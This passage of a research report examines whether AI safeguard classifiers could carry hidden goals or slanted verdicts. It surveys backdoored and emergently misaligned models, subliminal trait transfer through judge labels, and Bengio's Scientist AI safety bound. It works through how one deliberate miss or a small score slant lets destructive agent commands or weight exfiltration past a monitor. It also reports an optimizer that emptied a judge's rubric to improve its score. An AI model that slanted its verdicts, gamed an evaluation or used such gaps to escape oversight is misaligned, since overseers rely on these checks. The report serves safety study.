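Other researchers have since rebuilt the experiment with a public model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a version of Meta's small Llama-2-7B model that repeats a hostile phrase whenever a prompt opens with a deployment marker and otherwise acts as a helpful assistant.

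These models did not need memory to change their behavior when their trigger appeared. The condition was in the weights, and each answer depended only on the current prompt. This qualifies the earlier point that a stateless safeguard cannot carry out plans that require patience. It can't decide to hold back today and act next week, but training can give it a response that it produces only when it receives a particular input.

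In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task changes a model's behavior in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on about 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. When they asked about other subjects, the model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers in the original study was 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked because the results were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

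*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control models that helped to identify the cause. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the requests in its training examples gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The insecure code alone therefore did not explain the effect, and Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depended on whether the training examples implied bad intentions.

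The effect does not depend on code either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced it by training on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions for each. They also produced it through reinforcement learning, where the only feedback was a number from a grader that rewarded wrong answers. This suggested to them that training drew on something already present in the model, because the number carried so little information.

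To look for it, they compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning and broke them down into about 2.1 million features, each a direction in the space of activations. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was especially influential. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the behavior. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar results in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). By strengthening single features, they raised the rate of misaligned answers in well-behaved models to as much as 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found many stories about villains and domination. A general model may therefore contain the material for a broad disposition before anybody trains it as a safeguard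 classifier.

#### How common and how lasting the effect is

Later studies disagree about how easily emergent misalignment arises. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code showed it in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. The effect also tended to appear late in training, after the model had learned its task. In five of the seven runs that showed it, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned.

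*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 13 training sets and measured how far each model moved from its original behavior (0) toward the worst possible score (1). Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly moved. The researchers saw no clear link between a model's size and how far it moved, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, well below the range where Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects. Some of the Ministral result may reflect lost ability, since the model also did worse on general tests. Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero score may be partly due to its design, because the training method could be applied to only part of its network.

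At the higher end, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 26.8% of answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned after fine-tuning on medical data, 34.5% after finance data and 27.3% after sports data. The effect is sometimes large, but it depends heavily on the model, the data and the length of training.

This misalignment can also be easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. To look for traces that the standard questions would miss, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When they added an instruction to format the answer like code, the rate rose to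 22.3% for models with 20% insecure code and to 25.0% for models with 90%.

In another test, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Training on benign data after the insecure code reduced misalignment more than mixing the two. After 10,000 benign examples, the rate of misaligned answers with the code-style instruction fell to 0.41%, compared with zero for the original model.

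#### What the experiments leave open

Researchers chose the training data in these experiments to produce bad behavior or to see whether it would spread. The results show that weights can store conditional and broad dispositions, but they don't show that ordinary safeguard training puts them there. Wang and colleagues also tried conditions closer to normal development. When they trained a model on real programming tasks where it could earn reward by cheating, it did not become broadly misaligned, though it became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight. Human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the model was already slightly misaligned before fine-tuning or was slightly incoherent after it.

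These dispositions are also not necessarily goals. A model that writes flawed code whenever its prompt contains a certain year may do so regardless of what the flaws would cause. Some of the emergently misaligned models produced statements in chats about wanting power, but such statements are weak evidence that a model chooses its outputs for their effects.

The models in these experiments wrote code or free text, and none served as a safeguard. The closest parallel from safeguard training is Martin and Roger's harm-trained model, which kept answering "yes" about harmful conversations when asked an unrelated question. Nobody had deliberately trained it to do this, and the habit persisted across calls because it was in the weights. But the habit was a response to a type of conversation, and there was no sign that the model was trying to bring anything about by its answer.

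## The case that training decides whether there is a goal

If a model's weights can encode a goal, whether a particular safeguard has one depends on how it was trained. Training tests many versions of a model and keeps those that score well. On this view, a model is likely to prefer an outcome only if training favored versions that brought it about, and removing memory and tools afterwards makes little difference. Yoshua Bengio, who launched the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build the Scientist AI, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that the problem reduces to "how we train a system to be honest".

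### Training on outcomes and training on outputs

Training methods differ in how much they reward a model for what happens in the world. Suppose a developer trains a model with a company's share price as the reward. The model takes many actions a second for years, and training strengthens whatever made the price rise. If the resulting model is competent at all, it is almost certainly a powerful agent, because training selected it for pushing the world into a certain state.

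Reinforcement learning on today's language models is a milder case. It often rewards an outcome, such as a program that passes its tests, but each attempt is short and involves little interaction with the outside world. At the other extreme, the objective depends only on the model's output. A classifier trained on stored labels is scored on whether its answers match them, and any effects those answers might have had don't change the score.

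Fine-tuning a safeguard on labeled transcripts belongs at this far end. During this training, the safeguard's verdicts don't affect whether any agent stops or continues, so a slant that would keep some AI system running earns no reward. Training usually penalizes the slant, because slanted scores fit the labels less well. This is a better reason to expect no goal than the safeguard's lack of tools, because it concerns how training shaped the weights.

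A known exception to this argument is a model trained to copy the outputs of a powerful agent. Its training objective depends only on its outputs, but it may still act much like the agent. The exception is relevant to most safeguards because they start from general language models, which learn to continue text written by people, who have goals.

It is also unclear how much the spectrum matters for very capable models. A system that models the world well will probably form hypotheses about itself and the consequences of its answers, whatever its objective. Agency also helps with difficult work, so a developer may have to use more computing power to reach a given level of ability with a method that does not reward outcomes. The extra computation could bring back some of the agency the method avoided.

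A thought experiment supports this doubt. Suppose a developer drew network weights at random until one network happened to predict well, which would take impossibly long in practice. This process would not reward the network for outcomes, but there is little reason to trust the resulting network more than a trained one. Removing the reward for outcomes removes one cause of goals, but a capable network might still have goals for other reasons.

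### A fixed target, a single answer and short theories

The 2025 Scientist AI proposal starts from a training objective that is isolated from the world, meaning that the model's score depends only on a fixed dataset and its own parameters. The model would therefore be unable to raise its score by changing the world. An agent that learns from reward can do this, in the worst case by seizing control of the reward itself, much as a grown bear can take the fish it had to do tricks for as a cub. A forecaster scored on its long-run accuracy in the real world would not be isolated in this sense, because it could raise its score by making the world more predictable.

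Bengio's group also wants each query to have exactly one correct answer, so that a hidden preference cannot influence which answer the model gives. Queries that contradict the training data threaten this, and so do self-fulfilling forecasts. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. The same bank may survive if the forecaster announces that it is sound, so either forecast could come true.

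In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues handle such cases by treating the release of a forecast as an action. The predictor answers questions such as "How likely is the bank to fail if the system announces 90%?", which has one correct answer. A separate program, the scaffold, then looks for an announcement that would be accurate once released. If it finds several, it chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the least harmful. As *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out, this moves the choice from the predictor to the scaffold rather than removing it. The move helps because people can read the scaffold's rules far more easily than they can find a preference in the predictor's weights. A safeguard faces the problem less often than a forecaster does, since whether a command deletes a file doesn't depend on the safeguard's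 score.

The 2025 proposal also relies on a bias toward simple theories. The Scientist AI would weigh many theories of the world, and each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its prior probability (its probability before any data come in). A theory that needs ten extra bits to encode a hidden agenda therefore starts out 1/1,024 as probable as the same theory without the agenda. An elaborate agenda would probably need many more than ten bits. It would also use some of the limited computation available, which would tend to make the theory's predictions worse.

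This comparison assumes that the two theories are otherwise identical. If a theory containing an agent were shorter overall, the same rule would favor it. The critic of the 2018 classifier argument similarly suggested that a goal and a search procedure can be simpler than a full solution. The penalty also applies to the theories the system considers, not directly to the neural network that evaluates them. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that produces the network's weights, could in principle leave a goal in the network even if none of the favored theories contained one.

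### Consequence-invariant training

The 2026 paper addresses this gap by examining which networks training is likely to find. Its predictor, Q, estimates the probability that a statement y is true given a context x, written Q(y | x). The target is P_n(y | x), the probability that ideal Bayesian reasoning would reach from a neutral prior and n recorded observations. A loss J(Q) measures how far Q is from the target and equals zero only if Q matches the target on every query.

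The training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that it never rewards a predictor for what its released answers cause, or for what anyone expects or wants them to cause. This applies to the objective, the rule for updating the weights, and the choice of which saved version to keep. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers. Training may penalize it for forecasting a harmful event wrongly, but not for making a forecast that leads to one.

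LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then throws the game. Rewarding him after the match for an accurate prediction would encourage this, but rewarding him for explaining matches already played would not.

A developer breaks the rule even by trying several versions of a safeguard in production and keeping the one that draws the fewest complaints, because the complaints result from the safeguard's verdicts. A later training run may use results from deployment only as ordinary records of what happened.

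Bengio and colleagues also state the idea mathematically. If two futures are equally likely given the entire past, such as the two results of a coin toss, swapping them throughout gives every predictor a mirror image that treats heads as the original treats tails. Consequence-invariant training must treat a predictor and its mirror image alike for every such swap. A process that rewarded predictors for making heads come up would not meet this requirement, because it would favor one predictor over its mirror image. In the random-walk example, this symmetry ruled out steering toward any target except zero.

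The condition has no effect when past evidence already distinguishes two futures, because they can't be swapped. It may therefore offer little protection against a slant toward one particular AI system, since two real systems have different histories and aren't interchangeable like heads and tails. The paper also concedes that the condition is hard to verify from a model's behavior. Exactly how the condition relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences is still unresolved.

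### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even if training gives no reward for consequences, a dangerous predictor could still arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues address this risk with an argument about coordinated errors, which they break into three claims.

1. Difficult and harmful goals take many coordinated underestimates of harm, or very large ones.
2. Predictors that err in this coordinated way are rare, even among predictors with the same loss.
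3. Training does not concentrate on them, because no part of the training signal directly picks them out.

Turning these claims into a bound requires a definition of danger. The designers name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and compare two systems. One releases its predictions whenever its own guardrail estimates that the added risk is low, and the other never releases any. A predictor counts as dangerous if the releases raise the log-odds of the event by more than a chosen amount. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a rise from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7.

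The next step sorts predictors into loss bands, which are groups with nearly the same value of J. Training obviously moves predictors from high-loss bands to low-loss ones. The bands make it possible to ask a separate question, which is whether training makes dangerous predictors more common among those with about the same loss. Two numbers capture the answer:

- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band at the start of training, when the weights are still random.
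- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within any band.

The theorem then states that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

In the proof, the overall probability of a dangerous predictor is a sum over all bands. Each band contributes the probability that training lands in it, multiplied by the dangerous fraction there. That fraction is at most R_shell at the start, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell afterward in every band. The probabilities of landing in the bands add up to 1, so the overall probability has the same limit.

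Suppose R_shell is one in a billion. If C_bad is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is 100 million, the probability is at most one in ten. Once C_bad reaches a billion, the upper bound is 1, so the theorem rules nothing out.

The paper has a simpler argument, which doesn't need C_bad, for a predictor that training has brought very close to its target. If ideal reasoning from the data would be safe behind the guardrail, a close enough copy of it is safe too. The theorem matters for the imperfect predictors that training produces before that point, which would include any real safeguard.

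### How well the premises hold

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because many errors have to occur together. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 damaging replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

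A geometric argument in the paper's appendix supports the same expectation. Suppose a predictor's errors can vary in 10,000 directions, of which 100 matter for a particular harm. If predictors in a band are spread evenly over all directions, those 100 account for 1% of the total squared error on average. If a predictor is dangerous only if they account for at least 5%, the appendix's formula implies that fewer than one in 10^89 predictors in the band are dangerous.

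These numbers are so small because the calculations leave out common causes. All calls to a model share the same weights, so a single fault can produce all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a million generally tended to underrate slow psychological harm, about one in a million could make every error in the chatbot example, and R_shell would be nearer to 10^−6 than to 10^−20,000. The paper presents the chatbot figure only as an illustration and says that the theorem does not assume independence. It also says that the geometric estimate can fail if the harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors with the same loss commonly differ.

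R_shell is especially hard to estimate for accurate predictors. A network with random weights almost never predicts well, so researchers can't sample the low-loss bands by starting many networks at random. A random network can hardly do anything complex, so it would be surprising if one could carry out a complex plan. But an accurate predictor of human behavior has to model planning and deception, and the bound requires dangerous predictors to be rare in its low-loss band too.

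The limit on C_bad is an assumption. Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because, when training doesn't reward consequences, it can favor dangerous predictors only if danger happens to be linked to something that affects training, such as gradient size. But such links may not be rare. If a general habit is easy to learn and also leads to missed harms, training may favor it for reasons unrelated to harm.

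Researchers cannot compute either factor directly. They could refute a low estimate of R_shell by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove they are rare. The theorem is therefore best read as specifying what would have to be true for training to be safe.

The argument also doesn't cover harms that need only one modest error. In the auto mode example, a single wrong "no" is enough to delete the shared branches. If 1% of the predictors in some band make that error, and the error alone makes them count as dangerous, R_shell is at least 1% and a C_bad of 100 already makes the bound useless. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes either. If the data don't reveal a hazard, even a predictor that matches its target perfectly will miss it.

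Another gap is that some of the predictor's internal beliefs might never be expressed in words, as Bengio and colleagues accept. The predictor draws on hypotheses stated in ordinary language, and training penalizes explanations that do not fit its own probabilities. Bengio and colleagues also accept that an optimizer hidden in the weights might produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They reply that such an optimizer would either be detectable in the explanations or have to make coordinated errors, which the theorem covers. That reply depends on the same assumption about C_bad. Bengio makes a similar concession in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, claiming that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie.

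The proof of the bound does not use statelessness. If C_bad were large, the theorem would give no assurance even about a stateless predictor.

### Safeguards that began as language models

Most safeguards that companies use in 2026 were not trained in the way the theorem describes. Most began as models trained to continue human text, a starting point that Bengio's group wants to avoid by training its predictor from scratch. The predictor's dataset would also present human text differently. It would record a company's statement that its product is safe only as something the company said on a certain date, and the predictor would have to estimate from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

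Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, suggest that some models may break safety rules to protect other AIs because they imitate human drives. If they are right, this tendency is especially concerning in a safeguard, because its job is to judge other AIs.

After this first stage, developers usually reward the language model for completing tasks or giving answers that people approve of. LawZero argues that training a model to please people makes it "care" about the consequences of its outputs, in the minimal sense that those consequences influence what it outputs. That is close to this report's definition of a goal.

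The last stage of training, fine-tuning on labeled transcripts, may well satisfy the plain rule against rewarding consequences, but the theorem compares a trained model with the models that training started from. If developers start from language models, R_shell becomes the largest fraction of dangerous models within any band of those language models, and no geometric argument shows that this fraction is tiny. A safeguard can keep a disposition from an earlier stage even if the final stage is harmless, and a safeguard made only by prompting a general model skips this fine-tuning.

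The experiments on emergent misalignment give this worry empirical support. Fine-tuning on insecure code rewards a model for matching fixed answers, and no real-world outcome affects the score. That puts it at the supposedly safe end of the spectrum, yet it made some models misbehave broadly, apparently by drawing on something already in the general model. Even if no goal was involved, the result is a reason not to judge a safeguard by its last stage of training alone. The result also fits LawZero's decision to change the data and the starting weights as well as the objective.

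Critics of the Scientist AI doubt that a system can learn enough about causes without acting, since seeing two things occur together does not by itself show which one causes the other. A system can learn part of this from the order of events and from what people have written about causes. The objection is also weaker for a safeguard than for a research tool, because people have already described at length the effects of many commands that a safeguard judges.

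Experiments would have to show whether a different training history produces a better safeguard, and the 2026 paper reports none. It suggests fine-tuning a pre-trained language model on the relabeled data with the new objective and looking for gains in safety and reasoning. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA and said it had yet to train and evaluate the core components at scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the honest model as still under construction. Some critics expect it to arrive too late to matter, because leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match.

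## How much one missed case or a slanted score can do

A safeguard without tools affects the world only through its verdicts, so a preference in its weights can do no more harm than wrong verdicts can. The two examples below use invented numbers to show how much harm that is. In one, the safeguard deliberately misses a single case, and in the other, it shifts its scores for one kind of case by a small, steady amount.

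### One deliberate miss

Suppose that a safeguard judges a million cases, that 100 of them are harmful, and that it ordinarily misses 2% of the harmful ones. On average, two harmful cases get through. Now suppose that the safeguard has a goal that depends on one particular harmful case. It always passes that case and judges the other 99 as before, so the expected number of misses is

1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98

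The catch rate falls from 98% to about 97%, a difference that chance alone often produces. The probability that the chosen case passes rises from 2% to 100%.

How bad this is depends on how much the damage varies between cases. If all 100 would do the same damage, the expected damage rises by about half. If the chosen case would do 1,000 units of damage and each of the others would do one, the expected damage rises from about 22 units to about 1,002. The catch rate is the same in both situations because it counts every harmful case equally.

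### A slanted score

A preference could also shift a score without determining the verdict. Suppose harmless cases score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3, both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the software blocks anything above 2. A harmful case passes if its score falls more than one standard deviation below the average for harmful cases, which happens 15.9% of the time.

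Now suppose that the safeguard lowers its score by 0.5 for one kind of harmful case. These cases score around 2.5, only half a standard deviation above the threshold, and 30.9% of them pass. Out of 1,000 such cases, the software lets through 309 instead of 159. If they make up 1% of all harmful cases, the overall miss rate is

0.99 × 15.9% + 0.01 × 30.9% = 16.0%

The overall rate has moved by about a tenth of a percentage point, while the rate for the favored kind has nearly doubled.

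The same slant has less effect when the evidence is clearer. For cases that normally score around 5, lowering the score by 0.5 raises the miss rate from 0.1% to 0.6%. A small slant therefore matters mostly in borderline cases, where an unbiased safeguard also makes many mistakes.

An upward slant blocks legitimate work. In the same example, the software wrongly blocks 2.3% of harmless cases. Raising the score by 0.5 for one kind of harmless case increases the rate for that kind to 6.7%, but if that kind makes up 1% of harmless cases, the overall rate still rounds to 2.3%. The slant could also look like useful caution, because raising the score by the same amount for harmful cases of that kind would cut their miss rate from 15.9% to 6.7%.

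The cost of a wrongful block depends on what happens next. Anthropic reports that a false alarm in auto mode usually costs the agent one retry. But repeated blocks can end the job, because auto mode terminates the process at its limit of twenty denials when it runs without a user interface. With the invented rates above, an agent whose work needs 300 checks would expect about 7 wrongful denials without the slant and about 20 with it. (Auto mode's measured rate of wrongful blocks is much lower.)

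*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that even a guardrail that stopped every unsafe output could create risk through what it excludes. Its main theorem concerns language models that can produce any finite string of text. For such a model, a program can block every output a policy forbids and pass every output it permits only if some algorithm can always decide whether an output breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The theorem does not show how often such errors happen in practice, but it gives developers a reason to measure the harm from blocking permitted outputs as well as the harm from passing forbidden ones.

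### When one verdict is decisive

A single deliberate error does serious damage only under four conditions:

- The input reveals which case is important.
- The verdict alone decides whether the harm happens.
- The result is hard to reverse.
- No other check catches the error.

The safeguard cannot pick out the important case if the input does not show which one it is. If it passed one of the 100 harmful cases at random and judged the rest as usual, the important case would have about a 3% chance of passing, compared with 2% for an unbiased safeguard and 100% for one that recognized the case. Slanting scores requires less information, because the input only has to show what kind of case it is, such as which company's agent issued the command.

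Some commands do a lot of damage at once, so a single verdict can be decisive. In one incident that Anthropic describes, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, but a wrong verdict could have let them destroy all of that work in progress. A verdict isn't decisive if the harm also requires other failures, or if a blocked agent can reach the same result by a permitted route.

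When the safeguard misses an action that can be reversed, the only loss is the time it takes to notice and repair the damage. To compare sessions, Anthropic had a model grade harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Unlike deleted rows, which a backup can restore, leaked code can't be made secret again. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without consulting the safeguard because the user can review those edits and restore earlier versions through version control.

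Another check reduces the damage in proportion to what it catches. If a second reviewer independently stops 90% of the harmful cases that reach it, the chosen case passes 10% of the time instead of always. But the reviewer has to see the case. In auto mode, only commands the fast filter flags get a second look, so a harmful command it misses will run. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which adds a check where a single miss would do the most harm.

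A slant can matter even when no single verdict is decisive, because small effects add up over many cases. If a safeguard interrupts one company's agents three times as often as another's, each interruption may be trivial and reversible, but over a year the difference could influence which product customers choose. A slant can have this effect only if the input reveals the kind of case, many cases lie near the threshold, and nobody compares the totals.

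### Verdicts that outlast the call

Other software can store a safeguard's verdicts and use them later, so a verdict can affect decisions that the safeguard never sees.

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents a system that ranks language models, partly by the compliance scores AI judges have given them, to choose which one should answer a request. The system automatically excludes any model whose score falls below a set minimum. Suppose the minimum is 0.70 and a model deserves an average of 0.73. If the judges score it 0.05 too low, its average falls to 0.68 and it receives no more requests, although no single score looks unusual.

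Scores can also decide what people review first. In the earlier example, suppose reviewers have time only for cases that score above 3. They read half of the ordinary harmful cases but only 31% of those whose scores the safeguard has lowered by 0.5. If the developer then trains the next safeguard on the reviewers' corrections, fewer of those corrections will cover the kind of case the first safeguard favored.

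A third use is automatic improvement, where errors can have larger effects. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running systems in which one model rewrites a prompt and keeps the version that scores best. In an early prototype, the optimizing model replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning ratings, and the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings were, so the system adopted the empty guide. In another case, the software that loaded human decisions had corrupted a label, and the optimizer deleted correct compliance rules to match it. Wahi concludes that such a loop selects for errors in the evaluation instead of averaging them away.

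Wahi's later design includes a judge with no memory and no tools, much like the safeguards discussed here. It approves or rejects proposed changes to a prompt, and a separate program with memory applies the approved ones. The judge retains nothing between decisions, but the edited prompt affects every later run. To limit the judge's influence, Wahi lets fixed mechanical checks overrule its approvals.

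A safeguard's verdicts can last most directly as training labels. If a developer uses them to train the safeguard's successor, the successor learns to reproduce them, including any slant. Wahi's code-quality benchmark shows how easily a model's judgments can become the standard of correctness. Engineers scored 15 folders of code, and a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of their scores on average scored the other 39. Any consistent error in the model's scores would then have counted as correct.

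Recent experiments have begun to address whether training on another model's outputs can pass on more than the outputs themselves appear to contain.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a trait from training data that seem unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. In one example, they prompted a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest without showing it the owl prompt.

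*Nature* published the study in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data*, student models trained on a GPT-4.1 teacher's output mentioned its favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favorite. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher also gave harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

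The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and the student were the same underlying model. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Cloud explains that training a student to resemble its teacher in one respect tends to make it resemble the teacher in others. Copies of one model encode information in nearly the same way, so a change that brings the student's numbers closer to the teacher's can bring its other answers closer too. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters had left meaningful traces of the trait in the data. Cloud replied that even the model that produced the numbers could identify the trait behind them no better than chance.

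#### How general the effect is

Later findings conflict on how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many independent ways it can change each block of weights. They found the effect only at intermediate ranks and saw none when they retrained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time without it.

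Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this result in November in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each rank and found that the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and declined steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully retrained student. But full retraining also passed on the preference when the researchers used far more data. Penalties that keep a model close to its original weights also strengthened the effect, although developers might expect them to prevent it.

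The effect also occurs with training data other than number sequences. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight new training tasks it tested, using the same base model for teacher and student. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a setting in which transfer does not require a shared base model. A small model scored an existing collection of 740,000 preference pairs, each consisting of a better and a worse answer. Training other models on 25,000 pairs selected using these scores made them more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on a random selection did.

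#### Traits that pass through a judge's labels

A safeguard usually supplies labels instead of text, so experiments with AI judges are more relevant to it. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student model wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A judge prompted to love cats, for example, then determined which sequence counted as best and which as worst. Each comparison gave the student only one bit of information, and the student had written all the numbers itself.

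Training on these labels increased the student's preference for the judge's animal, and training on the reversed labels reduced it. The effect was weaker for pandas than for cats or lions, and in some cases it grew in a second round. The student and the judge were both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers also isolated the bias by subtracting a neutral judge's score from the biased judge's, which made transfer easier than it would be with an ordinary judge.

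*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) removed that advantage. The student models wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge scored eight attempts at each prompt. Training then favored the attempts that scored above the group's average. Kim and Choi compared each student with an otherwise identical one whose judge preferred a different animal.

Of 48 combinations of model, judge, type of text and animals, 17 showed a shift toward the judge's animal that met the researchers' statistical standard, and two produced too few valid lists to test. In two combinations, the researchers removed the difference between the judges' scores so that both twins received the same reward, and the transfer disappeared. They detected no transfer in any single combination where the judge and student were built on different models.

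The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. The animals that students named in their answers changed in only two combinations. Kim and Choi also tested judges prompted to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. Some students moved toward the judge's disposition, and the choices implied by their probabilities changed by up to one percentage point. In two of the twelve combinations, the student ended up further from the judge's disposition than its twin did.

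These judges scored lists by the probability they assigned to the text, not by whether it was harmful. The experiments therefore show that a judge's scores can carry an unrelated preference, but they don't show that a safeguard's verdicts do. A developer who uses a safeguard to label data for a successor built on the same base model would meet the condition under which transfer is most likely. Martin and Roger's monitors also relied on small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model, and transfer in Feng and colleagues' experiments was strongest with add-ons of that general type. Building the successor on a different base model would probably reduce the risk of subliminal transfer, but the successor could still learn directly from slanted labels.

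### Harms that need many errors

One objection is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors, so one missed case or a slightly slanted score would have little effect. The safety argument of Bengio and colleagues relies on this claim.

The bell-curve example shows how much the number of errors matters. Suppose a harm happens only if the safeguard wrongly passes every one of several dangerous steps, and chance errors are independent. The probability of the harm is then at most the product of the probabilities of wrongly passing each step.

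| Wrong verdicts the harm needs | Unbiased safeguard | One step always passes | Every score 0.5 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 100% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 15.9% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 1 in 99 million | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 128,000 |

With ten steps, one deliberate miss hardly helps. The slant makes the harm almost 800 times as likely, but still very unlikely. To give all ten steps an even chance of passing, the safeguard would have to lower each score by about 2.5, so that dangerous steps scored almost the same as harmless ones. The obstacle is how large these errors would have to be. Coordinating them would not be a problem, since every call runs the same function.

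The objection is therefore strong for harms that build up gradually. Bengio and colleagues give one example, an AI system that concentrates economic, computing or political resources in the hands of one actor. That would take many decisions over a long time, and a reliable verdict on any essential step could interrupt it.

The objection is much weaker when one approved action completes the harm, as when an agent publishes a secret, deletes the only copy of a database or releases instructions for a weapon. A plan with many steps can also depend on a single verdict, because the safeguard has to err only on the steps an unbiased one would have blocked. For example, an agent might plan and carry out a file leak in twenty steps, nineteen of which are ordinary reads and edits that never reach the safeguard or that it would rightly pass. The safeguard then has to be wrong only about the remaining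 step, the upload.

A slanted model's errors can also spread if a developer uses its verdicts as labels to train several safeguards. Those safeguards may all make the same mistake, which makes a harm that has to get past each of them more likely.

Some harms, such as escape from human oversight, can involve both coordinated errors and a single decisive one. Bengio and colleagues list escape among the harms that need coordinated errors, and their examples include persuading operators to turn off monitoring and copying the model's weights to an outside server. Persuasion would probably take many exchanges, but copying the weights could take one command. If the safeguard is the last check on that command, one wrong verdict is enough to let the copy out. The copy would still need computers to run on and a way to avoid discovery, which the safeguard's verdict could not provide.

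## Whether slanted verdicts show a goal or only a bias

Suppose a developer finds that a safeguard scores one company's agents lower than the evidence warrants. Harmful commands get through whatever the cause, so it is fair to ask why anyone should say the safeguard has a goal. On the deflationary view, a classifier that errs in one direction has a bias, and calling the bias a goal adds nothing anyone could test.

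### The case for calling it a bias

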